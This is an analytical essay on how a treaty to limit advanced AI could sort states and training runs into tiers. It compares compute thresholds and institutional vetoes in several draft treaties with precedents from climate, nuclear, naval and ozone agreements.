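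The draft sorts training runs by the computation they use. Anyone may carry out a run below 10²² FLOP without telling the authorities. Above that, a party must report the run before it starts and supply the code, an estimate of the FLOP and supervised access to the data. The developer may use only techniques on an approved list. Above 10²⁴ FLOP the draft prohibits training, but the coalition's technical body can make exceptions for uses such as medical technology and self-driving cars.

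The prohibition would apply well below the frontier. Training Llama 3.1 405B, for example, took 38 times as much computation as the limit allows. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit partly because developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less computation.

A separate limit covers post-training, the further training that turns a new model into a useful product or improves an old one. The draft bans post-training runs above 10²³ FLOP, and counts any further training of a model that existed before the agreement as post-training. Scher and colleagues estimate that developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025. Anyone can download many of these models, so no treaty can stop people from using them, but states could prevent large improvements to them. Without the separate limit, a company could add almost 10²⁴ FLOP of new training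 to one of these models.

To enforce these limits, the draft also requires any cluster of AI chips with more computing capacity than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, to be in a declared facility that inspectors can monitor. Parties would have 120 days to find and register these clusters. They would then have to update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips.

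The number 16 comes from a calculation. In a low-precision format, an H100 can sustain about 10¹⁵ operations per second if it runs at half its peak speed. The time that 16 of them need to reach the monitoring threshold is therefore

10²² ÷ (16 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 625,000 seconds, or about a week.

Sixteen chips would take about two years to reach the 10²⁴ FLOP limit, which makes secret training on a small cluster impractical. The post-training limit of 10²³ FLOP is less secure, because the same chips could reach it in about ten weeks without being inspected. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that people could pass the monitoring threshold on undeclared chips, and suggest that the hardware limit might have to fall to eight chips, but this would only extend the ten weeks to twenty.

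The hardware rule also affects many more countries than the ban on large training runs. According to MIRI's 2026 *Summary* of the agreement, 16 H100s is about the size of a cluster at a well-funded university laboratory. A Chilean university with 24 of them would have to register the cluster and admit inspectors, even if it had never trained a language model. The draft's monitoring of chip factories would mostly affect places such as Taiwan and South Korea, and its restrictions on research into better training methods would apply wherever the researchers work.

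### Equal limits, unequal powers

The draft limits training and chips in the same words for the United States, China and Chad. But it gives the power to run the agreement to an Executive Council whose only initial members are the United States and China. The council acts only by consensus, and either member can veto the technical body's decisions.

The two powers also have privileges over individual projects. A monitored training run anywhere in the world needs written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site. The technical body must give both governments all information it receives. A sale of chipmaking equipment between two other parties, say by a Dutch company to a German one, would also need approval from both governments.

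The MIRI draft is far from the chemical convention on challenge inspections. It requires a consensus of the Executive Council for each one, so the United States and China could each veto an inspection of their own sites, while Brazil could not. Scher and colleagues rely on the two powers to fill this gap by watching each other with satellites and other intelligence, and the draft forbids parties to interfere. That might reassure the two governments about each other, but it would offer less to a country without a large intelligence service, which would have to trust what those governments told it.

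The two powers have one additional burden, since only council members pay the regular budget. The draft applies the same limits to everybody but charges the leaders more and gives them much more control.

Scher and colleagues defend this structure by arguing that no agreement could work without the two leading AI powers and that a small council can change the rules quickly. In an emergency, the head of the technical body could even change a threshold for up to 30 days without waiting for the council. Such speed looks valuable after Salisbury. The vetoes also have a purpose, because neither power would halt its own projects if the other could later loosen the limits without its consent.

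This argument supports a veto over the thresholds better than control over the whole treaty. Amendments would take effect when the council agreed on them, and other parties could only make recommendations. Under Article 40 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, an amendment normally binds only the states that accept it, but a treaty can provide otherwise. A state that joined the MIRI agreement would consent in advance to changes it could not vote on. Leaving would also be hard, because the state would have to give 12 months' notice and surrender or disable its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment.

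Enforcement is also more equal on paper than in practice. The draft would permit any party, as a last resort, to sabotage or bomb facilities developing superintelligence, and the other parties would promise not to retaliate. Very few states could do this to a distant country, and none could safely do it to the United States or China. The council would review each attack afterwards, but if it followed its consensus rule, either power could block a finding against itself.

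The same thresholds can be used with a council of more than two members. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by two members of MIRI, sets the same limits on training and chips but has a council of 15. Five seats go to the permanent members of the UN Security Council, and the parties elect the other ten members by region. Most decisions, including approval of a challenge inspection, need only a majority. Every party contributes to the budget and has a vote in a conference that sets overall policy. This version would be easier for middle powers to accept but harder for the United States and China, because other members could outvote them. MIRI now describes the council as "initially and perhaps ultimately" consisting of the United States and China.

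### Other drafts

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap for advanced artificial intelligence* (Miotti, 2023) gives no state special status. Each party would regulate AI systems above 10²¹ FLOP and prohibit those above 10²⁴. The prohibition covers possession and use as well as development, so it would outlaw many existing models that the MIRI draft lets people keep. The treaty is simple, but it lacks most of the institutions it would need. Parties would report their own hardware and negotiate an inspection agency later. Two states with no frontier developers could bring the treaty into force, since it requires only two ratifications, compared with 65 for the chemical convention.

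*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a Conditional AI Safety Treaty that regulates dangerous models without banning a whole class of them in advance. Developers of models above a compute threshold would have to undergo audits of their models, security and management. If the auditors found an unacceptable risk, the states concerned would have to ensure that development paused. A network of AI safety institutes, which are mostly government bodies that test models, would have the authority to set the threshold and judge the risk.

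All parties have the same duties under this treaty, but only those with an institute would help decide what the duties mean. Scholefield and colleagues list institutes in Britain, the United States, the EU, Japan, Singapore, France and Canada. They say the treaty needs China, which is not on the list. China would therefore have to either have an institute in the network or accept other countries' judgement, and the second seems unlikely.

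*Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues, 2024), published by the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, proposes four tiers of risk. It would leave low-risk AI to national governments and require a licence under common safety standards for higher-risk AI. Only an international joint laboratory could develop and run very high-risk AI, and nobody could develop AI that posed an extreme risk to humanity until adequate safety measures existed. The third tier is the most unusual, because it would take the most advanced permitted work away from every national company. The burden would fall almost entirely on American and Chinese developers, while other countries might gain a share in research they could not afford alone.

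| Draft | Oversight begins | Prohibition begins | Who adjusts the limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10²² FLOP | 10²⁴ FLOP | technical body, with American and Chinese vetoes |
| If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies | 10²² FLOP | 10²⁴ FLOP | technical body, with approval from a 15-member council |
| Miotti | 10²¹ FLOP | 10²⁴ FLOP | an agency that the parties would create later |
| Scholefield and colleagues | one threshold, still to be chosen | no fixed point; a pause if the risk is unacceptable | AI safety institutes |
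| Cass-Beggs and colleagues | "higher-risk" AI | "extreme risk" AI | council and standards agency |

Proposals agree on the form of the rule but differ widely on the threshold. Across the wider set that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed, regulation begins anywhere from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP, a factor of ten thousand. A threshold at the lower end would cover many universities and small companies, while one at the upper end would cover only large developers.

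### Whether such rules are neutral between rivals

ICT4Peace, a Swiss foundation, has argued that duties based on capability are neutral between rivals. This is an advantage for an agreement between the United States and China, because neither government has to accept a lower rank and each can tell its public that the other has the same limits.

A threshold can be neutrally worded and still favour one side. Scher and colleagues concede that their agreement "cedes the U.S. technological lead in AI", because a halt stops the leader from extending it. But their decision to let people keep existing models favours the leader, since whoever has the best models when the treaty begins can go on using them. Miotti's ban on possession would remove that advantage. Both rules apply to everyone, yet an American negotiator would probably prefer to let people keep existing models, and a Chinese negotiator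 would probably prefer the ban.

Controls on hardware raise the same problem. The MIRI draft lets the Executive Council limit chip production to replacing old chips and allowing modest growth. If the council shared out the new chips in proportion to existing stocks, it would preserve the American lead in computing capacity. To judge how neutral a threshold is, negotiators could list the projects it would stop on the first day and the projects each country expects to start over the next few years.

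### One training run, three countries

Treaties bind states, but companies do most of the training, so a rule about activities must identify which state must enforce it. Suppose a Canadian company trains a model in Malaysia on chips that a Japanese firm owns and rents out, and the run uses 5 × 10²³ FLOP. The MIRI draft requires each party to report runs of this size by "any entity within its jurisdiction" but does not define jurisdiction. All three governments have some connection to the run, and each might prefer to leave the reporting to another.

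Under a territorial rule, **Malaysia** owes the duty because the computing takes place there. This is the most practical answer, since the Malaysian authorities can enter the building, count the chips and cut off the electricity, and no other government can do this without Malaysia's consent. But they may not know what a foreign customer is running. A company could also split a run of 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP equally between Malaysia and Brazil, so that each host would see only 6 × 10²³, which is below the prohibition threshold, although the whole run is above it. And if Malaysia had not joined the treaty, nobody would owe the duty.

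Under a nationality rule, Canada owes the duty because the developer is Canadian. Canada can require the company to report all its training worldwide, so it would discover the divided run, but it cannot send inspectors to Malaysia uninvited. The company could also escape by training through a Malaysian subsidiary. International law normally gives a company the nationality of the state where it is incorporated, as the International Court of Justice confirmed in *Barcelona Traction* (1970), so the subsidiary would be Malaysian. Japan would owe nothing for the training itself under this rule, though it could owe a separate duty to make its firm register the chips.

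A control rule gives the duty to whichever state has power over the people who can stop the run. Which state that is depends on what control means. If it means ownership of the developer, Canada owes the duty even when a Malaysian subsidiary does the training. If it means the ability to switch off the chips, Japan owes it, provided the Japanese firm has kept that ability. If it means control of the site, the duty returns to Malaysia. A treaty that left "control" undefined would let each government argue that one of the other two owes the duty.

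Control rules can also cause disputes between allies. In 1982 the United States extended its restrictions on equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline to the foreign subsidiaries of American companies. A Dutch court ordered one of them, Sensor Nederland, to deliver its goods anyway, and the United States dropped the restrictions within months. If Canada forbade a run that Malaysia had approved, the Malaysian subsidiary could face a similar conflict.

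Article VII of the Chemical Weapons Convention requires each party to prohibit the banned activities on its territory and anywhere else under its jurisdiction, not to permit them in any place under its control, and to extend its criminal law to its nationals abroad. The last duty covers people but not companies. A similar clause in an AI treaty would cover the Canadian engineers who worked in Malaysia but might not cover their employer, so the drafters would need to add companies and the subsidiaries they control.

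Scher and colleagues take a related approach to banned research. They consider a company in one country whose employee in a second operates chips in a third. Their draft forbids parties to fund, host or supervise banned research, or to supply chips for it, so each state is responsible for the part under its authority. This method would also suit training. Malaysia would inspect the site, Canada would make the developer report its total computation, and Japan would make the owner register the chips and keep the means to shut them off.

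Shared duties can lead each government to assume that another is doing the work. The treaty should therefore require the host state to file the main report, and the developer's home state to file it if the host fails to or is not a party. In the Malaysian case, Canada would have to report the run or stop its company from doing it.

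## Lists that name states

A treaty that names the states in each tier avoids the jurisdictional problem of the Canadian company in Malaysia. Each government looks for its name in an annex list, which is attached to the treaty and names the states in a tier. Nobody has to measure anything, and a parliament that ratifies the treaty knows exactly which duties it is accepting.

A list also lets negotiators strike a separate bargain with each state. If one government will only join on easier terms, the others can write those terms next to its name without finding a general rule that justifies them. But the list reflects conditions on the day of signature, and moving a state to a different place on it later usually requires that state's consent.

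### The climate lists of 1992

The climate convention has two lists. Annex I originally had 36 names: the 24 members of the OECD (a group of mostly rich market economies), 11 former communist countries, and the European Economic Community. These parties promised policies to limit their emissions, aiming to return them to 1990 levels. Annex II listed only the OECD members and the Community, who also had to help pay for developing countries' efforts. Every state outside Annex I counted as developing.

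Rajamani explains that parties identified themselves as belonging to Annex I, and that the result broadly matched OECD membership at the time. Self-identification made these lists easy to agree on in 1992, but without a test for membership, no one could later show that a country was in the wrong place.

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 went further and gave almost every state in Annex I its own number. Its Annex B expresses each party's permitted emissions as a percentage of a base year, usually 1990. The first commitment period ran from 2008 to 2012, so the calculation was

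permitted emissions = base-year emissions × percentage × 5

A country that emitted 100 million tonnes in 1990 and had a figure of 92 could emit 460 million tonnes over the five years. UNFCCC's *Targets for the first commitment period*, a page from the convention's secretariat, shows how far the numbers varied:

| Party | Change from base year |
|---|---|
| European Community, Switzerland | −8% |
| United States | −7% |
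| Canada, Japan | −6% |
| New Zealand, Russia, Ukraine | 0 |
| Norway | +1% |
| Australia | +8% |
| Iceland | +10% |

The 15 states then in the European Union pooled their targets and redistributed them among themselves. Germany took on a 21 percent cut in emissions so that Portugal could increase its own by 27 percent.

Negotiating a separate target for each named state got these states to agree, but it also produced some strange results. Russia could meet its target of no increase without doing anything and still have permits left over to sell, even though that target sounds stricter than Australia's. Russian industry had collapsed with the Soviet Union, and the country's emissions were already about a third below their 1990 level when the negotiators met.

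### The Senate's objection

States outside Annex I had no targets, and the protocol lost its largest emitter, the United States, as a result. The U.S. Senate's *S. Res. 98* (1997), passed 95–0 less than five months before the Kyoto conference, named China, Mexico, India, Brazil and South Korea among the countries that would escape new limits. The senators called the exemption "environmentally flawed" and expected developing countries' emissions to overtake those of the United States and other OECD members as early as 2015. They also opposed any agreement that would seriously harm the American economy.

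The resolution was not binding, but a treaty needs the consent of two thirds of the Senate. The Clinton administration signed the protocol in 1998 and never submitted it, and the Bush administration announced in 2001 that it would not ratify. Canada ratified but withdrew, effective December 2012.

The senators had a fair point about the list. Mexico had joined the OECD in 1994 and South Korea in 1996, so by the reasoning used in 1992 both belonged in Annex I, but neither was listed. The senators' forecast also proved too cautious about China, which by itself overtook the United States in annual carbon dioxide emissions in about 2006.

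### Thirty years of small corrections

The 1992 drafters foresaw that the lists would need updating. Article 4(2)(f) required the parties to review them by 31 December 1998 and to consider amendments, "with the approval of the Party concerned". This condition determined the outcome, because a government that benefited from being off the lists could refuse to be added.

At Kyoto the parties replaced Czechoslovakia with its two successor states and added Croatia, Liechtenstein, Monaco and Slovenia. In September 1998, three months before the deadline, UNFCCC's *Review of information and possible decisions under Article 4.2(f) of the Convention* (1998) recorded that no other party had asked to join either list. The review did not change the status of any large developing emitter.

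Turkey spent years trying to get off the climate convention's lists. It appeared in both Annex I and Annex II because it was an OECD member when the convention was adopted in 1992, although it was much poorer than most other members. Only parties can propose amendments, and Turkey had refused to join the convention on these terms, so Pakistan and Azerbaijan proposed its removal in 1997. UNFCCC's *Proposal to amend the lists in Annexes I and II* (2001) describes consultations at successive conferences that ended without consensus. In 2000 Turkey offered to stay in Annex I if it could leave Annex II and receive special treatment. The parties agreed to roughly these terms in 2001, and Turkey joined the convention in 2004.

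In 2021, Turkey still wanted to leave Annex I. Its *Proposal from Turkey to amend the list of Parties* (UNFCCC, 2021) pointed out that half of the ten largest emitters were not in the annex, and that the Montreal Protocol classed Turkey as a developing country. It also said that when the list was drawn up, Turkey emitted 3.88 tonnes per person, against an Annex I average of 14.37. The argument was good, but Turkey stayed on the list, and in April 2025 it was still filing its emissions inventory as an Annex I party (UNFCCC, 2025).

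Kazakhstan proposed adding itself to Annex I in 1999, and the next year it used a clause that lets an unlisted state volunteer for the main Annex I duties. UNFCCC's *Decision on the questions of implementation with respect to Kazakhstan* (2023) dates its Annex I status under the Kyoto Protocol from 17 September 2009. It remained outside Annex I under the convention itself, so it was in two tiers at once. The trade in emission permits was a likely attraction, since Kazakh emissions, like Russian ones, had fallen steeply after 1990.

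Malta and Cyprus joined Annex I more easily. Both had joined the European Union in 2004 and later asked to be added to the list. The parties agreed to add Malta in 2009 and Cyprus in 2011. Cyprus and the EU cited the island's "changed political circumstances" in UNFCCC's *Letter dated 18 May 2011 from Cyprus and the European Union* (2011).

Apart from the successors of Czechoslovakia, the states added to Annex I since 1992 all wanted to be listed, and together they have about 8 million inhabitants.

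The procedure for bringing a change into force also matters. An amendment to the convention's annexes binds every party after six months unless that party objects in writing, and the changes made at Kyoto took effect in August 1998 without objection. But an amendment to Kyoto's Annex B needs active acceptance by three quarters of the parties. In 2006 the parties agreed to add a target for Belarus, which had not yet joined the convention when the protocol was negotiated. The target was for a period that ended in 2012. Although nobody seems to have opposed the amendment, only 30 parties had accepted it by May 2025, out of about 144 needed, according to the United Nations' *Amendment to Annex B of the Kyoto Protocol* (2006).

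### How much the lists still covered

According to the UN Environment Programme (UNEP, 2024), the Annex I members of the G20, a group of large economies, produced 28 percent of the world's greenhouse gases in 2022. The G20 members outside Annex I produced 48 percent, including 27 percent from China alone. Counting a few smaller Annex I states, such as Ukraine and Norway, the annex's total was roughly 30 percent.

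The share in 1990 can be estimated by working backwards. Annex I emissions fell by 19.5 percent between 1990 and 2022, according to UNFCCC's *National greenhouse gas inventory data for the period 1990–2022*, while world emissions rose by about half. So

Annex I share in 1990 ≈ 30% × 1.5 ÷ 0.805 ≈ 56%

This comparison is rough, partly because the two sources treat forests and farmland differently. But the heavier tier's share of emissions clearly fell from more than half to less than a third. The listed states did cut their emissions, but most of the decline in their share came from growth elsewhere.

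The Center for Global Development, an American think tank, attributes about half of all greenhouse gas emissions since 1850 to countries outside Annex I. This weakens one possible defence of the lists, that they were about responsibility for the past, which changes slowly. Countries outside Annex I have far more people than those in it, so their emissions per head are still much lower, but a list of states cannot show that difference.

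### What Paris kept

By 2015, the developed countries refused to keep using lists that assigned different duties to different groups of states, while the large developing emitters wanted to keep them. The Paris Agreement avoided the choice by requiring each party to prepare a "nationally determined contribution", a plan for limiting emissions whose content the party chooses. Rajamani calls this self-differentiation. Parties must explain why their plans are fair and ambitious, but they choose the criteria, and the five-yearly review may assess only their collective progress.

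Almost every state could join on these terms because none had to accept a rank. But the parties gave up any means of ensuring that their individual plans would together do enough for the climate. That tradeoff would be worse for the most dangerous kinds of AI, where one state's lax plan could undo every other state's precautions.

The Paris Agreement still separates developed from developing countries where money is involved. Developed countries must provide finance and report every two years on what they expect to give, while others are only encouraged to do so. Badanova notes that the Green Climate Fund, which pays for projects in developing countries, serves only states outside Annex I. She asks whether a state that moved from developed to developing status could now claim that money. The 1992 convention also remains in force, with its annexes and the reporting duties that depend on them.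 Turkey is in Annex I of the convention but signed the Paris Agreement as a developing country.

### A class that closed before the treaty opened

Article IX(3) of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that "manufactured and exploded" a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China had done so, with China the last in 1964. The treaty doesn't name these five privileged states, but no other state can now qualify, so the definition has the same effect as a list of their names.

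The treaty opened for signature in July 1968, eighteen months after the cut-off. A cut-off in 1970 would have given any government close to a bomb a reason to hurry. India exploded its first device in 1974 and gained nothing under the treaty. To join today, it would have to give up its nuclear weapons and join as a state without them. South Africa did this, dismantling six bombs before it joined in 1991.

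The drawback is that the legal classes no longer match who has nuclear weapons. India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea all have them, but none is in the privileged class. Conversely, Britain would legally remain a nuclear-weapon state even if it scrapped its last warhead. Changing the definition would take an amendment, which any of the five recognized nuclear-weapon states can block.

For nuclear weapons this rigidity is mostly a strength, because updating the class would reward proliferation. An AI treaty that let existing leaders keep privileges could set its cutoff date in the past for the same reason. Promising special status to every state with a frontier model by the end of next year would start a race to build one. But if the class carries extra burdens, a closed list rewards states that develop the capability later, because they escape those burdens, as happened with the climate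 lists.

### Forty-four vetoes

Annex 2 of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 names 44 states that must all ratify the treaty before it can enter into force. The list does not create tiers of duty, because the treaty places the same ban on all its parties.

The negotiators listed the states that had taken part in the 1996 session of the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva and also appeared in the IAEA's tables of countries with nuclear power or research reactors. Several governments, including Britain, China and Russia, wanted a formula that would cover India, Pakistan and Israel without singling them out. The resulting list included all three, along with Bangladesh, Peru and what is now the Democratic Republic of the Congo, which had research reactors but no prospect of a bomb.

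India objected to the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty making India's ratification a condition of entry into force without its consent, and it has never signed. Neither have Pakistan and North Korea. China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and the United States signed but did not ratify, and the US Senate voted the treaty down in 1999. Russia ratified in 2000 but revoked its ratification in November 2023, which brought the number of required ratifications still missing to nine. The treaty is not in force, although more than 170 states have ratified it.

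Such a list makes sense because a test ban without the United States, Russia or China would bind mainly countries that were never going to test. The mistake was to let every country with a reactor block the treaty too, and to provide no way around a refusal. The parties can't amend the list, because the amendment procedure applies only once the treaty is in force.

An AI treaty would face the same choice. If it needed ratification by the United States and China, each would have a veto, but each already has one in practice. If it also needed ratification by every country with a large data centre, one government with a grievance could hold up all the others. Miotti's draft has the opposite problem because any two states can bring it into force, even if neither is the United States or China.

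### Battleships in a ratio

After the First World War the United States, Britain and Japan were all building expensive new battleships. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 stopped the race by giving each of five powers a ceiling on the total tonnage of its capital ships, meaning battleships and battlecruisers:

| Power | Tons | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 5 |
| British Empire | 525,000 | 5 |
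| Japan | 315,000 | 3 |
| France | 175,000 | 1.67 |
| Italy | 175,000 | 1.67 |

The treaty also named the ships each navy could keep. Japan had asked for 70 percent of the American figure. It settled for 60 percent, and in exchange the United States and Britain agreed not to build new fortifications or naval bases in much of the western Pacific.

Japan did quite well on paper, because the American economy was several times larger and the United States could have built far more than five battleships for every three of Japan's in an open race. Katō Tomosaburō, the navy minister who led the Japanese delegation, accepted the ratio partly for this reason. But many officers in his navy saw it as a public statement that Japan was a second-class power, and their view gained support. In 1934 Japan asked for an equal ceiling. When the others refused, it gave notice on 29 December, and the treaty expired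 at the end of 1936.

The ratio was only one reason Japan renounced the treaty. Japan had invaded Manchuria in 1931 and left the League of Nations in 1933, and a government on that course would probably have rejected any naval limit before long. Still, the ratio gave the treaty's opponents an argument that anyone could understand. A list that puts numbers next to names makes rank visible, and a state may come to resent its rank even when that rank serves its interests. In early 2025 the United States had about five times as much computing capacity as China, according to Pilz and colleagues. An AI treaty that allotted capacity to the two countries in that proportion would be more lopsided than the one Japan renounced.

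Yet the treaty held for fourteen years, and the powers scrapped or cancelled dozens of ships. It had a fixed term, which the climate annexes lack. A government can accept an unflattering number more easily if it knows when negotiations will reopen.

### Three dated lists for AI

If negotiators had wanted an annex of leading AI states, a simple rule would have been to list every state whose developers had trained a language model with at least a tenth of the training compute of the largest model. Each developer counts toward the state where its parent company is based. The approximation from the first section, 6 × parameters × tokens, estimates the compute for any model whose developer has published both numbers.

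The first list dates from 30 November 2022, the day OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the second from 31 January 2025:

| Model | State | Parameters | Tokens | FLOP | Share of largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **November 2022** | | | | | |
| PaLM (Google) | United States | 540 billion | 0.78 trillion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 100% |
| BLOOM | France | 176 billion | 0.37 trillion | 3.9 × 10²³ | 15% |
| Jurassic-1 (AI21 Labs) | Israel | 178 billion | 0.3 trillion | 3.2 × 10²³ | 13% |
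| GLM-130B (Tsinghua University) | China | 130 billion | 0.4 trillion | 3.1 × 10²³ | 12% |
| YaLM (Yandex) | Russia | 100 billion | 0.3 trillion | 1.8 × 10²³ | 7% |
| **January 2025** | | | | | |
| Llama 3.1 (Meta) | United States | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 100% |
| Qwen2.5 (Alibaba) | China | 72 billion | 18 trillion | 7.8 × 10²⁴ | 21% |
| Falcon (Technology Innovation Institute) | United Arab Emirates | 180 billion | 3.5 trillion | 3.8 × 10²⁴ | just under 10% |
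| DeepSeek-V3 | China | 37 billion in use at a time | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 9% |

The list of **late 2022** has four names: the United States, China, France and Israel. France's place is debatable, since an international group built BLOOM using a French public supercomputer. The list also had a bigger error that only people at a few companies could see, because OpenAI had finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 but didn't announce it until the following March. The research group Epoch AI later estimated its training compute at about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, eight times PaLM's. Only American developers had reached a tenth of that, 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so the list wrongly included China, France and Israel. It didn't omit any state that belonged on it.

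A perfectly informed negotiator would have listed only the United States. That list would have been correct at the time, but it would have left China in the lighter tier just as its companies were about to catch up.

By early 2025, the published figures put two states on the list, the United States and China. The United Arab Emirates falls short of the threshold by about 0.3 percent, far less than the error in the approximation. France's exclusion is also doubtful, and probably wrong. Mistral had not published how many tokens it used to train Mistral Large 2, a model with 123 billion parameters, but about 5 trillion would have been enough for France to qualify, a third of what Meta used for Llama.

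Once again, though, the largest model was not yet public. Elon Musk said in early January that his company xAI had completed the main training of Grok 3. Epoch AI estimated its training compute at roughly 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which raises the cut-off to about 4 × 10²⁵, slightly more than Llama used. By that cut-off, the list was right to exclude France but, as far as published numbers show, wrong to include China.

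Few people that month would have called China's place on the list a mistake. On 20 January DeepSeek had released R1, a model built on DeepSeek-V3 that came close to OpenAI's best public model on tests of mathematics and programming. DeepSeek-V3 had used less than 1 percent of Grok 3's training compute. If the list was meant to identify states with very capable models, China belonged on it and the rule was flawed.

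The calculation is no longer possible for late 2026. OpenAI and Google stopped publishing parameter and token counts for their leading models in 2023, so the denominator is unknown. A negotiator would have to rely on weaker evidence, namely where the companies competing for the lead have their headquarters and which countries hold most of the chips. Both point to the United States and China, so by that standard no name is clearly wrong.

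Three omissions are open to dispute, depending on the list's purpose. France has Mistral, Britain has much of Google DeepMind's research staff, and the United Arab Emirates agreed in 2025 to host a very large data-centre campus for American companies. If the heavy tier is for states that could stop a dangerous training run on their own soil, the Emirates might be the most serious omission.

The rule is invented, and a different fraction would change the results. At a twentieth instead of a tenth, Russia would have been on the 2022 list. But if negotiators had written that year's four names into an annex, France and Israel would have been hard to defend as leading AI powers by late 2026. The climate lists took decades to become that outdated. Both governments would have had a reason to ask to be removed, and Turkey's experience suggests that the other parties might have spent years discussing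 the request.

The United States and China are on all three lists. A drafter could name those two with some confidence, for instance as states that must ratify before the treaty takes effect. The evidence for naming any other state might be out of date before the treaty is signed.

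## Numerical tests that sort states

A treaty can assign states to tiers by a numerical test instead of naming them. For example, any country with more than a certain number of AI chips could belong to the tier with heavier obligations. Such a test can cover countries that the negotiators did not have in mind, and a country can change tier without an amendment to the treaty. The MIRI draft also sets numerical thresholds, but they apply to individual training runs or data centres, not to whole countries.

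The best-known example is Article 5 of the Montreal Protocol, which determines who may phase out ozone-destroying chemicals ten years late.

### Three hundred grams per head

To qualify for the delay, a party must be a developing country and consume less than 0.3 kilograms per head each year of the first chemicals the protocol controlled. These were CFCs, used in refrigerators and spray cans, and halons, used in fire extinguishers. Under the current text, the Ozone Secretariat's *Article 5*, a party could meet the condition on the day it joined or at any time until 1 January 1999.

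Consumption means production plus imports minus exports, with each chemical weighted by how much ozone it destroys. A tonne of halon-1301 counts ten times as much as a tonne of CFC-12. Suppose a developing country of 10 million people uses 2,000 tonnes of CFC-12 and 50 tonnes of halon-1301:

(2,000 + 50 × 10) tonnes ÷ 10 million people = 0.25 kg per head

This country qualifies. With 100 tonnes of the halon it would reach exactly 0.3 kilograms and fail.

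The same figure is a ceiling for parties that use the delay, so a country whose consumption grew past it would break the treaty. The ceiling was low per person, since Americans used more than a kilogram each in 1986. But China, with about 1.1 billion people in 1990, could have consumed 330,000 tonnes a year, between a quarter and a third of world use in 1986. The drafters accepted a large total because they thought it unfair to deny poorer people refrigerators that richer people already had.

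### Who counts as developing

A party must pass the numerical test and also be a "developing country", a term the protocol does not define. At their first meeting, the parties adopted a list of developing countries, which Ecolex's *Decision I/12E* (1989) reproduces, so the numerical test applies only to states on that list. It includes Singapore, Kuwait and Romania but not Turkey or South Africa.

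In 1991 the parties to the ozone treaty added Turkey to the list of developing countries, noting that the World Bank, the OECD and the UN Development Programme all classed it as developing. Turkey had failed to get the same treatment in the climate lists. According to the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision III/5*, the parties also asked a working group to define criteria for future applicants. A year later the group recommended having no criteria, and the parties noted this advice and kept judging each application separately, as *Decision IV/7* records. The lack of criteria presumably suited governments that might later need to apply or to refuse an applicant.

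The main reclassifications show the two gates at work:

| State | Year of decision | New tier | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turkey | 1991 | lighter | status in other organisations |
| Bahrain, Malta | 1993 | lighter | consumption below 0.3 kg |
| Georgia, Moldova | 1996, 1997 | lighter | status in other organisations |
| South Africa | 1997 | lighter | both, plus promises |
| Kyrgyzstan, Armenia, Turkmenistan | 2000, 2002, 2004 | lighter | own application |
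| Slovenia, Malta, Cyprus, Romania, Croatia | 2000, 2004, 2005, 2007, 2013 | heavier | own request |

South Africa met the numerical test when it joined in 1990, consuming less than 0.3 kilograms per head, but it was not on the list, so it had the duties of a developed country. Its government later complained, in the Ministry of Environmental Affairs and Tourism's *Reclassification of SA to "Developing Country Status"* (1997), that this classification had ignored the majority of South Africans. The other parties agreed to reclassify it as a developing country after it promised not to resume using chemicals it had already given up, and not to ask for money to meet commitments that developed countries had already made, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision IX/27*.

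All five states that have moved to the heavier tier did so voluntarily, and all were joining the European Union or had recently joined. EU law already required them to phase out these chemicals quickly, so they had little to gain by staying in the lighter tier.

### Complying into the lighter tier

Within a few years, the parties noticed a flaw in the numerical threshold. In September 1993, nine countries on the list had the heavier duties because their consumption was, or appeared to be, too high: Bahrain, Brunei, Cyprus, Kuwait, Malta, Saudi Arabia, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. They had to give up halons by the start of 1994 and nearly all the other chemicals by 1996. But complying would bring their consumption below 0.3 kilograms, which would then qualify them for a ten-year delay.

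Countries reclassified as developing under the Montreal Protocol would stop paying into its fund for developing countries and could start drawing on it. The Ozone Secretariat's *Issues Relating to the Reclassification of Developing Country Parties* (1993) put the possible cost at about $450 million, plus $186 million to close South Korean factories.

Governments supplied their own figures and had money at stake. Jordan's first report put it in the heavier tier. Jordan protested that the data were wrong, submitted new figures and moved to the lighter one. Bahrain, which had paid none of its contributions for 1991 to 1993, also revised its figures. Both revisions may have been honest corrections, since few countries had good records of refrigerant imports. The Secretariat nevertheless suggested that Jordan should be the last state to gain an advantage this way.

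To limit the damage, the parties agreed in 1994 that a state could correct its data for a given year but could not change tier for that year as a result (Ozone Secretariat, *Decision VI/5*). A state that moved down could use only what remained of the ten-year grace period. The parties also urged such states not to ask the fund to pay for their national programmes, but did not forbid them to.

An AI treaty with a compute test could have a similar problem. A state that reported dismantling enough chips to fall below the threshold would leave the heavier tier, and inspections might become less frequent just when the other parties most wanted to know whether the chips were gone.

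### The American attempt to move China

By 2010 almost every party had stopped using CFCs and halons, so Switzerland and Chad would now both pass a test based on them. Only the list, which includes China, still separates the tiers.

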